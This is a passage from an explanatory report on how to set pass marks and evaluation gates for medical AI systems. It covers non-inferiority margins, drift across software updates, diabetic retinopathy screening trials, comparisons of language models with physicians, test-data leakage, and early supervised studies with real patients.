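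A badly run non-inferiority trial also favours the AI. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. In a superiority trial, the same weakness makes a pass less likely. A test set full of easy cases would make a medical AI and clinicians look more alike, as would clinicians in the comparison group consulting the AI. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

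### Margins and the cost of errors

In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, the AI passed a non-inferiority test against radiologists despite having a lower area under the curve (0.91 versus 0.95). The lower limit for the difference was −0.078, so the AI passed with the chosen margin of 0.10 but would have failed with a margin of 0.05.

*Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports that evaluators of a UK breast-screening AI rejected the traditional margin of 10 percentage points and chose 5, adding that even this might be too large. For every 1,000 women with cancer, a 10-point loss of sensitivity means 100 more missed cancers, and a 5-point loss means 50. Counting missed cancers is a better way to start choosing a margin than copying one from an earlier study.

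The next step is to compare the harm of a missed case with that of a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, the AI missed 10 fewer ill people than the specialist but raised 63 more false alarms. It therefore does less harm if one missed case is worse than 6.3 false alarms. Whoever sets the pass mark can ask patients and clinicians how many false alarms they consider as harmful as one missed case, before anyone sees the scores.

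The same ratio helps to set the margins. Suppose a missed case is as harmful as 20 false alarms. A 5-point loss of sensitivity among the 100 ill people means five more missed cases, which are as harmful as 100 false alarms, or an 11-point loss of specificity among the 900 healthy people. If only 10 of the 1,000 were ill, the same loss of sensitivity would be as harmful as a loss of about 1 point of specificity. Many studies set both margins at 5 points, which implies a judgement about relative harm that the researchers probably did not make.

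*Targeted test evaluation* describes a related method, by Pepe and colleagues, for setting the minimums. It starts from the probability of disease that would justify the next step, such as a biopsy. Suppose 10% of the people tested are ill, and follow-up is worthwhile if at least 20% of those flagged are ill. A positive result must then raise the odds of illness from 1:9 to at least 1:4, a factor of 2.25. That factor equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), so a test with 85% sensitivity needs a specificity of at least 62%. If only 1% of the people tested are ill, the factor is 24.75 and the specificity must be at least 96.6%. A pass mark set for a specialist clinic may therefore be far too low for population screening.

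Developers have an incentive to argue for wide margins, because narrow ones require large trials. EMA's draft, which concerns medicines, rejects two common arguments for wide margins. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude an important loss of benefit, the sponsor should admit this rather than pick a margin the trial can meet. The sponsor also cannot widen the margin on the expectation that the new product will be more convenient or safer. Regulators can consider these advantages once the trial has demonstrated them.

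### What an average can hide

An AI can meet the pass mark on average but perform poorly for the patients who most need it. Suppose it detects disease in 90% of 900 ill patients from a common group, but in only 50% of 100 ill patients from a smaller one. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, so it would pass if the mark were 80%.

A separate minimum for the smaller group solves this only if the trial includes enough of its members. In the IDx-DR trial, the AI flagged 16 of the 19 participants (84%) whose optical scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The confidence interval runs from 60% to 97%, so the result is compatible with the AI missing two in five such patients. When groups are small, finding no significant difference between them is also weak evidence that the system works equally well for each. A gate should set a minimum number of patients for each group that matters, and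 limit the system's use to groups for which it has passed.

Averages also hide how serious the errors are. Two systems with the same sensitivity are not equally safe if one misses mostly early disease and the other misses disease that is about to cause blindness. IDx-DR flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form of the disease. A gate can set a higher minimum sensitivity for severe disease than for disease overall.

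### Downward drift

Each new system in a series can be non-inferior to the one before it while the series as a whole gets worse. If the first system is right on 80% of cases and each successor is 4 points worse than the last, every step is within a 5-point margin, but the fifth successor is right on only 60%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. The risk is greater for software because developers can release updates much more often than drug companies can release new drugs.

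Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how a series of individually acceptable updates can make a system worse. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and stayed within 5 points on the other. The simulated developer submitted updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and eight would lower both by 5. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both sensitivity and specificity ended up significantly below those of the original system.

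Comparing every update with the original version stops the decline at a fixed level, but lets a developer lose later improvements. In a second simulation, the updates improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparison with the original performed worst among the tested rules, while comparison with the latest version gave the best average performance. Feng and colleagues recommend requiring each update to be acceptable against all previously approved versions, and limiting the total number of mistaken approvals over time. This approach controlled drift in the simulations without blocking many good updates.

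Their guarantee assumes the patients and data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these protections can fail when the patients or data change. A gate's owner can reduce the risk by keeping the original version and retesting it alongside each update on recent patients. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends tying margins to the original evidence that the comparator worked.

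### Later retinal trials

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera. They explain that the FDA clearance thresholds were 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Subtracting margins of 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity gave null values of 75% and 77.5%, the same as in the 2018 trial. Both trials tested the AI against fixed performance goals, although the 2018 paper calls its endpoints superiority endpoints and the 2024 paper calls them non-inferiority endpoints.

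*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, with higher goals of 82% and 87%. The lower limits in the table are the lower ends of the 95% intervals.

| Study | Sensitivity (lower limit) | Tested against | Specificity (lower limit) | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop camera | 87.2% (81.8%) | 75% | 90.7% (88.3%) | 77.5% |
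| IDx-DR's successor, handheld, per eye | 79.6% (75.1%) | 75% | 88.4% (86.1%) | 77.5% |
| AEYE-1, desktop | 93.0% (83.3%) | 82% | 91.4% (88.2%) | 87% |
| AEYE-2, handheld | 92% (79%) | 82% | 94% (90%) | 87% |
| AEYE-3, handheld | 93% (80%) | 82% | 89% (85%) | 87% |

IDx-DR's successor passed on sensitivity by a tenth of a point, although its estimate of 79.6% was below the 80% threshold. Sensitivity fell to 64.5% (220 of 341 eyes) in a worst-case analysis that counted diseased eyes with unusable images as missed. This analysis is harsh, because the system refers patients with unusable images to an eye doctor. But the counts also imply that the AI flagged only 71% of the diseased eyes it could grade (220 of 311). The published 79.6% comes from a prespecified resampling method that adjusts the share of severe disease, so the pass seems to depend on that method.

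The AI also missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues say that none of these eyes had symptoms or needed immediate treatment, and that most of the abnormalities lay outside the area the camera photographs. Expert readers given the same images missed all 14 and nine more. Their overall sensitivity was 67.2%, which would have failed the gate. This is good evidence that the AI uses these images better than experts do, but patients also depend on the camera, so the gate has to apply to the AI and camera together.

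The estimates in all three AEYE-DS studies exceeded the goals. If the lower limits of the intervals must also exceed the goals, only AEYE-1 passes on both sensitivity and specificity, while AEYE-2 falls short on sensitivity and AEYE-3 on both. The intervals are wide because few participants had the disease. AEYE-1's sensitivity, for example, corresponds to detecting 53 of 57 patients with the disease. AEYE-2's participants were a subset of AEYE-1's, so it adds less evidence than a separate trial would.

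Dvey-Aharon and colleagues claim higher accuracy than both rival systems. The estimates support this claim, but the sensitivity intervals for AEYE-1 and IDx-DR overlap heavily, and the trials enrolled different mixes of patients. More than mild disease affected 12% of participants in AEYE-1, 24% in the IDx-DR trial and 39% in the 2024 trial. Only a trial that tests several systems on the same patients could settle the ranking.

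### How high the bar should be

One view is that the pass mark should be above expert performance, because ophthalmologists miss much of the disease. An autonomous system also has no doctor checking each result, and it can repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, treat performance below 90% as inadequate.

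One argument against a high bar is that it can keep out a system that is better than what patients have now. A high bar also requires a larger trial. A trial would need about 930 people with the disease to show, with 90% power, that a system with a true sensitivity of 93% exceeds 90%. At AEYE-1's rate of disease, that is about 7,600 participants. Showing that the same system exceeds 82% would take only about 100 people with the disease. AEYE-DS has not met the stricter test, since its sensitivity intervals all extend well below 90%.

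The opposing view is that the bar should depend on the care available. Abràmoff and colleagues, whose 2024 trial was funded by the system's manufacturer, cite data showing that only 15.3% of people with diabetes get regular eye examinations. To compare systems, they multiply sensitivity by the share of patients whose images the AI can grade and by the share of people it reaches. Before accounting for reach, the desktop system scores 87.2% × 96.1% = 83.8% and the handheld one 81.5% × 95.8% = 78.1%, using results per patient. The handheld system finds more disease overall if it reaches at least 7% more people. The researchers expect it to do so easily because clinics already own far more of the handheld cameras.

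The arithmetic is right, but the trial measured accuracy, not how many people the system would reach. EMA's rule against widening a margin for assumed advantages applies here. Some clinics might also replace the desktop system with the cheaper one, which would give their existing patients a less sensitive test. A person who receives a false all-clear may skip an examination that would have found the disease.

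A lower pass mark is easier to justify where people would otherwise go unexamined than where the AI would replace a working service. A gate can therefore set a minimum based on harm in every setting, and also require a comparison with existing care where there is any. A developer that cites wider access to justify lower sensitivity should have to commit in advance to how many more people the system will reach, and lose permission for wider use if it reaches fewer.

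## Testing on patient records and simulated patients

The first clinical test of a medical AI usually uses records of patients whom doctors have already treated, or patients played by actors or software. Wrong answers hurt nobody, so the test can include hundreds of cases, many of them dangerous. Passing should only qualify the system for supervised use with patients, and the decision to release it depends on the results of that use.

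A system doesn't have to beat specialists to be worth a supervised study, because a clinician will check its advice. It must still make very few errors that the clinician could overlook or catch too late. Average accuracy is a poor measure of those errors, but most of the best-known studies report it as their main result.

### Four comparisons with physicians

Four studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026 compared AI systems with physicians. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on emergency records. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* covers Google's AMIE and MIRA, which was developed at TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* covers Microsoft's MAI-DxO.

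| System and cases | Physicians | They had | They lacked | AI | Physicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1: 76 emergency patients, at triage | Two internists | The same text from the record | Contact with the patient | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| MIRA: 311 simulated emergency cases | Four specialists; a mixed team of residents and specialists | The same simulated patient and record | Contact with a real patient | 87.8% | 78.1%; 71.1% |
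| AMIE: 100 cases over several visits | 21 primary care physicians | Clinical guidelines | Speech and physical examination | 95% of first-visit plans appropriate | 72% |
| MAI-DxO: 304 very hard journal cases | Generalists | Reference works and the internet | Colleagues and specialists | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| MAI-DxO: 325 emergency cases | Generalists | Reference works | Colleagues and specialists | 80.3% | 46.8% |

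The o1 study by Brodeur and colleagues used the least artificial material, notes exactly as staff had written them at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two internists each listed up to five diagnoses at three points: triage, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission. A list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. Two other physicians graded the lists. One could not tell whether a person or an AI had written the list in 84% of cases, and the other could not tell in 94%. At triage, o1's lists were correct for 51 patients and the internists' for 42 and 38. At admission, o1's were correct for 62 and the better internist's for 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

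In an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose patients at random from those the hospital had admitted. The study therefore can't show whether the model recognises people who can safely go home. From the second point onwards, the notes also contained the treating doctors' reasoning. The internists saw the same notes, so the comparison is fair, but the model's 81.6% accuracy at admission was on cases that other doctors had already partly solved. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors are often more concerned with urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next than with naming the disease.

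Testing on finished records also skips part of a physician's job, because someone has already chosen which questions to ask and which tests to order. MIRA has to make those choices itself. It works inside a simulated hospital record with more than 85,000 possible actions, while a second AI plays the patient and reveals only what the real record contains. Its accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia, so its overall score depends heavily on the mix of cases. The physicians worked in German emergency departments and the records are American, which may partly explain why the physicians scored lower. Four specialists are also too few to represent specialists in general.

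The physicians compared with AMIE worked in an unfamiliar way, using text chat to consult with actors playing patients, whom they could neither hear nor examine. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a set of guidelines that both AMIE and the physicians could consult. AMIE matched the physicians on treatment decisions and did better on the precision of its plans and on following guidelines. Julie Jacko, a health informatics professor at the University of Edinburgh, told reporters that many of AMIE's advantages came from precise and complete plans rather than clear differences in clinical correctness. If she is right, the results still justify a supervised study but don't support a claim that AMIE treats patients better than doctors do.

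*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced MAI-DxO, describes a test that turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. MAI-DxO starts with a short description of the patient and must request all other findings from a separate AI. Inside the system, several AI agents play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. The test compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone, but specialists or teams usually handle such cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The generalists' 36% score therefore measures how well a doctor working alone handles very hard cases, which is a relevant baseline for a remote clinic but not for a teaching hospital.

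### References, colleagues and newer models

Physicians in Microsoft's first version of the study had much less help, as they could not consult textbooks, colleagues or AI. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the journal cases, while 21 physicians, each with 5 to 20 years of experience, averaged 20%. King and Nori wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance, but few doctors would attempt such a case in practice without looking anything up.

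KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026) reports that physicians in the 2026 study scored 22% without references and 36% with them. The AI's lead over physicians fell from about 65 points in the first study to 47 in the second, and access to references can explain 14 points of that 18-point drop.

The two sets of hard cases appear comparable, since both contain 304 cases from the same journal series and physicians without references scored almost the same on each. But the 2025 physicians completed only 36 cases each on average, according to eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*, while the AI attempted all 304. If the physicians' cases were harder or easier than the rest, the gap between 20% and 85.5% is partly due to the difference in cases. The comparison of 22% with 36% is a more reliable measure of the value of references because both figures come from a single study. The 325 emergency cases were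 new in 2026, so the 47% on those cases can't be used to judge whether physicians improved.

The choice of AI model also matters. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5 with a simple prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and that adding MAI-DxO raised this by about four points. GPT-5.5, a newer model, solved only 72% by itself, about seven points less than GPT-5, but almost 87% with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made no clear difference to either model's accuracy.

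Google's researchers found a different pattern with AMIE, whose specialised design helped the older model it was built on, Gemini 1.5 Flash, but gave the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash almost no advantage. That comparison replaced both the patient actors and the human graders with AI, so it is weaker evidence than the main study. Whichever pattern holds, a pass applies only to the combination of model and software tested, and the developer should repeat the test after changing either.

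### Physicians as authors of the marking scheme

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests health advice rather than diagnosis alone, using a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

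In a hypothetical example, the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 5 for explaining the possible causes clearly. An answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance scores 50%, the same as one that earns full points for the question and the explanation but never mentions emergency care, although the person could die after receiving the second answer. A gate that uses a rubric should therefore make some criteria compulsory, so that points elsewhere can't make up for missing them.

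Physicians also provided HealthBench's human baseline. Some wrote answers from scratch, and others tried to improve answers from AI models, succeeding with models from September 2024 but not with those from April 2025. This is good evidence of fast progress at writing advice that meets the benchmark's criteria, but weaker evidence about clinical skill, because a doctor who writes three correct sentences loses points for everything left out. A physician's score therefore depends partly on willingness to write at length, which the job rarely requires.

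OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 60%, when HealthBench was released, but several generations of models have followed. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested more recent models on 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish. Five specialists and three physicians in training also took part. Physician reviewers rated the plans for further tests and initial treatment, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale.

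| | First diagnosis correct | Test plan | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, a commercial system for patients. Doctorina's lead over Claude Opus 5 in diagnosis was no longer statistically clear when the researchers used a second run of Doctorina. The four general-purpose models have no such sponsor in the study, and all of them outscored the physicians on these three measures. On a looser measure, which also accepted the alternative diagnoses in the answer key, the physicians scored 85.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol (82.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (78.7%). In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak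 describes a similar dispute over whether general models beat specialised clinical tools, and notes that independent evaluations are lacking, as are data on whether either kind helps patients.

AI graders can also exaggerate an AI system's advantage. While designing AMIE, Google's researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose between AMIE's plans and reference plans. It preferred AMIE's on average 75% to 95% of the time, and the researchers attribute at least part of this to a known bias of AI graders towards AI-written text. They used the results only to compare AMIE designs. The same percentages would be poor evidence that an AI system outperforms physicians, because they may mostly reflect the grader's bias.

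### Cases with a clear answer

These tests can include only cases with a known diagnosis, which excludes many of the patients a clinic sees. Journals also tend to publish cases with unusual diagnoses. A system that readily suggests rare diseases will do well on such cases, but in a general clinic it could lead to needless tests for many healthy people.

Emergency records are closer to ordinary practice, but researchers select those too. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that Microsoft's cases came from 488 patients admitted from the hospital's emergency department, each with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The set leaves out patients who went straight to intensive care. MIRA's cases all belonged to eight disease categories. These cases don't show how a system handles a patient with vague symptoms whose doctors never find a cause.

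The recorded answers can also be wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of Microsoft's emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If that rate held for the unreviewed cases, even a perfect system would score only about 82% on them, close to MAI-DxO's 80.3%. The true rate may be lower if the clinicians started with the most doubtful cases. Such errors probably don't explain a 33-point lead over physicians, but they make it hard to rank two systems that both score around 80%.

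Three of the four studies also depend on one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Microsoft's emergency cases come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a freely available database of visits to the hospital between 2011 and 2019. MIRA's cases come from the related MIMIC-IV database, which the same hospital supplied, and the o1 study took place there. Three good results from one hospital are much weaker evidence that AI will work elsewhere than good results from three hospitals would be.

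### Leaked answers and missing findings

A model that saw a case during training may have memorized the answer. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this with o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, on 143 journal cases. The model included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training data ended (87 of 109) and 73.5% of cases from after (25 of 34). The difference was not significant, but with only 34 later cases, the true drop could be more than 20 points. A very large memorization effect is therefore unlikely, but the check does not rule out one large enough to change the result of a close comparison.

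Public databases carry the same risk. MIRA's developers could not rule out that its underlying models had been trained on the records used to test it. If they had, its score is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic estimate. The 76 emergency cases in the o1 study are less likely to have been in the model's training data, because the hospital has not made them public.

A patient's record can also reveal the answer if it includes later events. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which the record already shows that the patient received antibiotics. A model could then identify the sepsis from the doctors' response to it. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting off each record at the point when the system would have to decide.

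Simulation creates the opposite problem when the system asks for something the record doesn't contain. In Microsoft's test, the AI that supplies findings may then invent a plausible result. This keeps the encounter going and avoids hinting that the real doctors never ordered that test. But the invented result may be wrong for that patient, and nobody can check it. The more a system's choices differ from those of the original doctors, the more of the evidence it receives is invented.

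Text also omits much of the information a clinician uses, such as whether a patient looks grey and sweaty. MIRA's developers acknowledge that their simulated patient may give more structured answers than real emergency patients do. The AMIE supplement cites evidence that general-purpose models become considerably less accurate when they have to gather information themselves instead of receiving a written summary. AMIE's advantage in simulation also seems to have shrunk in practice, since a later study with real patients found no significant difference between its plans and physicians' in appropriateness or safety.

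### More right answers without fewer dangerous ones

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes that make a model more accurate also make it less dangerous. They gave 34 locally run models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, in text form, under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. If a model made a high-risk error and gave largely the same answer each time the question was repeated, the researchers classed this as dangerous overconfidence.

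| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Results of a single search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| An explanation by clinicians who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

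In the sixth condition, the researchers gave the model as much retrieved text as its input could hold. Accuracy was 74.0%, barely higher than with the question alone, and answers took one and a half times as long.

A hospital that chose by accuracy would pick the multi-step search over the single search. For every 1,000 questions, it would get 21 more right answers, but also 7 more high-risk errors and 23 more cases of dangerous overconfidence. The difference in high-risk errors is small enough that another set of questions might reverse it, and both kinds of search produced fewer of these errors than no search. The results show that a developer can't use a rise in accuracy as proof that dangerous errors have become rarer, though they don't show that accuracy and safety generally conflict.

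Wind and colleagues found that the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. Much of that difference probably comes from the clinicians' explanations, which no hospital could supply for a real patient without already knowing the answer. Comparing the two searches is more useful, because a hospital could deploy either. High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On the 15 worst, 53% to 97% of the models made such an error when given only the question. A small random sample could miss most of these questions, so evaluators should deliberately look for them.

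Other studies also show that a good average score doesn't guarantee safe care. In the Polish consultations, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's first diagnosis was right more often than the physicians', and its average treatment score was slightly higher. But reviewers rated 11.3% of its treatment plans very poor, compared with 6.0% of the physicians' plans. They reviewed the two groups separately, so the exact difference is uncertain. Even among the 123 cases that Doctorina diagnosed correctly, its plan for tests or treatment was rated below "good" in 23.

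In the o1 study, o1-preview wrote up its reasoning much better than physicians did on a set of teaching cases, but it was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses doctors must not miss. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) quotes Brodeur's warning that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient, an error that would not affect the model's score if only the diagnosis were graded.

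When MIRA's developers looked for dangerous advice, blinded specialists found no dangerous drug interactions, no wrong doses for patients with kidney problems and no risky painkiller prescriptions. This is encouraging, but finding no errors in n cases only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the specialists reviewed all 311 comparison cases, the rate could still be nearly 1%. MIRA also identified every patient who needed to be admitted. A system that admitted everybody would do the same, so the number of unnecessary admissions matters too.

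### A checklist for going on to patients

Whoever decides whether a system moves on to supervised use should write down the requirements for each of these points before seeing any scores, and should approve the system only if it meets all of them.

1. **Fixed system.** Test the exact combination of model, instructions, search tools and software that patients will meet. Repeat the test if any part changes.
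2. **Ordinary patients.** Use consecutive cases from the intended clinic, including people who went home and people who never received a firm diagnosis. Add cases from a hospital that played no part in development.
3. **No leaks.** Use unpublished cases from after the model's training data ended, and remove everything that staff recorded after the moment of decision.
4. **Checked answers.** Have clinicians review the reference diagnoses, including a random sample of those that the AI "got right".
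5. **A realistic comparator.** Give physicians the references, colleagues and software they have at work. If the AI will replace a specialist's opinion, compare it with specialists.
6. **The whole task.** If the system will question patients, make it question them in the test, with actors who forget things, contradict themselves and leave out important symptoms. Score its tests, treatment and referrals as well as its diagnosis.
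7. **A separate limit on dangerous errors.** Define these errors in advance and decide how many are tolerable. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a system needs about 3,000 relevant cases without a single one. If that is impractical, the supervised study has to assume a higher rate and protect patients accordingly.
8. **Repeated runs.** Give the system each case several times. Doctorina's first diagnosis changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in 22 of 150 cases between two runs, and a patient gets only one of those runs.
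9. **A supervisor who can catch the errors.** List the dangerous errors the system made and ask the clinicians who will supervise it to find them in a mixed set of its answers. If they miss too many, the system isn't ready for patients under their supervision, however high its accuracy.

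## Moving to supervised use with patients and randomised trials

Real patients type slowly, leave out symptoms and sometimes have a different problem from the one they booked an appointment for. After a medical AI has passed tests on records and simulated patients, researchers usually test it with real patients in two steps. In a small supervised study, clinicians watch the system in use for harm to patients and disruption to the clinic. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to have the system or not, and compare patients' outcomes.

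A system needs to meet separate criteria before supervised use with patients and before a randomised trial. A supervised study of 100 patients can reveal that a system is unsafe or unworkable, but it is far too small to show that patients recover better. A trial with thousands of patients can show that, but running it first would expose thousands of people to any fault that a few weeks of close observation would have revealed.

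The gate also has to specify whether the study tests the AI alone, a clinician with the AI, or a clinician alone. Most of the studies with records and simulated patients tested the AI alone, but hospitals usually plan to have clinicians use it.

### AMIE's first hundred patients

Google's AMIE had matched or outperformed physicians in consultations with patient actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Patients had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their physician, who received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which only the researchers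 saw.

Another physician watched each chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

- The patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers committed in advance to pausing after ten patients, and recruited nobody else until they had reviewed all the data.

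One hundred patients completed a chat, and the supervisors stopped none of the chats. At 95% confidence, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so if all those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stopped chats. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each version therefore handled only 50 chats, and its true rate of stops could be as high as about 6%.

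Supervisors spoke up in three of 100 cases without stopping the chat. One checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. This count is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%. None of the three remarks met the criteria for a stop, but in an unsupervised service nobody would have made them. A gate for this step should count every correction or addition by a supervisor as well as the stops.

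The participants were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose primary language was not English, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether it would recognise the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous. Screening also missed two patients, one with a pregnancy-related concern and one with a mental health concern, whose records gave different reasons for the visit. Their concerns emerged only after they had started chatting.

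Three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks later. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment (90%). The diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions for 73 patients and was the first suggestion for 55 (56%). For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, which rested on a clinician's judgement. The patient's physician had usually received AMIE's list before the visit, and if the list influenced the physician's diagnosis, it would have inflated AMIE's measured accuracy. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, though the 52 may have had more straightforward illnesses.

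Clinical evaluators, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in the quality of their diagnosis lists or in the appropriateness and safety of their plans. The physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The researchers did not set a non-inferiority margin, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that AMIE is as good. The physicians also had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript. The study therefore compared AI alone with clinicians who mostly had the AI's help, and no group of clinicians worked without it. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), two of the study's leaders acknowledge that it can't support quantitative claims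 about AMIE's benefit over the usual workflow, and they plan larger studies with controlled comparisons.

The study was more informative about workflow. Of the 114 patients who started, five could not finish because the system failed, and seven more because of technical trouble on their side or departures from the protocol. Physicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of them (27%) said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output. Staff had to email each transcript because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. Physicians' missing the output is a problem worth fixing before a trial. If it happens in 27% of visits, any benefit that depends on their reading the output shrinks to 73% of its full size, and detecting it takes nearly twice as many patients (1 ÷ 0.73² ≈ 1.9).

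### What researchers should report at each step

Each step has a reporting guideline. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers the first small-scale use of AI decision support in live care and has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials.

| | DECIDE-AI (early live use) | CONSORT-AI (randomised trial) |
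|---|---|---|
| The system | Version, input data, and how users see the output | Version, input data, output, and how the output contributed to decisions |
| The users | How researchers recruited and trained them, and how they improved with practice | The expertise they need |
| Use in practice | How much people used it, how often they disagreed with it and why, and changes to the workflow | How the researchers fitted it into the trial sites |
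| Errors | Rate, apparent cause, whether anyone could correct them, and effects on care | An analysis of the errors and how the researchers identified them |
| Comparison group | Optional | Essential |

DECIDE-AI lets researchers change the system during the study, as Google did with AMIE, if they report when and why they changed it and any change in outcomes afterwards. An unplanned change during a randomised trial makes the result hard to interpret, because nobody can tell which version produced it.

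Like STREAM, both guidelines cover only reporting. Whoever sets the gate therefore has to turn their items into requirements, such as clinicians reading the output in at least 95% of visits or supervisors correcting fewer than one chat in 50.

### MASAI: fewer readings, and possibly fewer missed cancers

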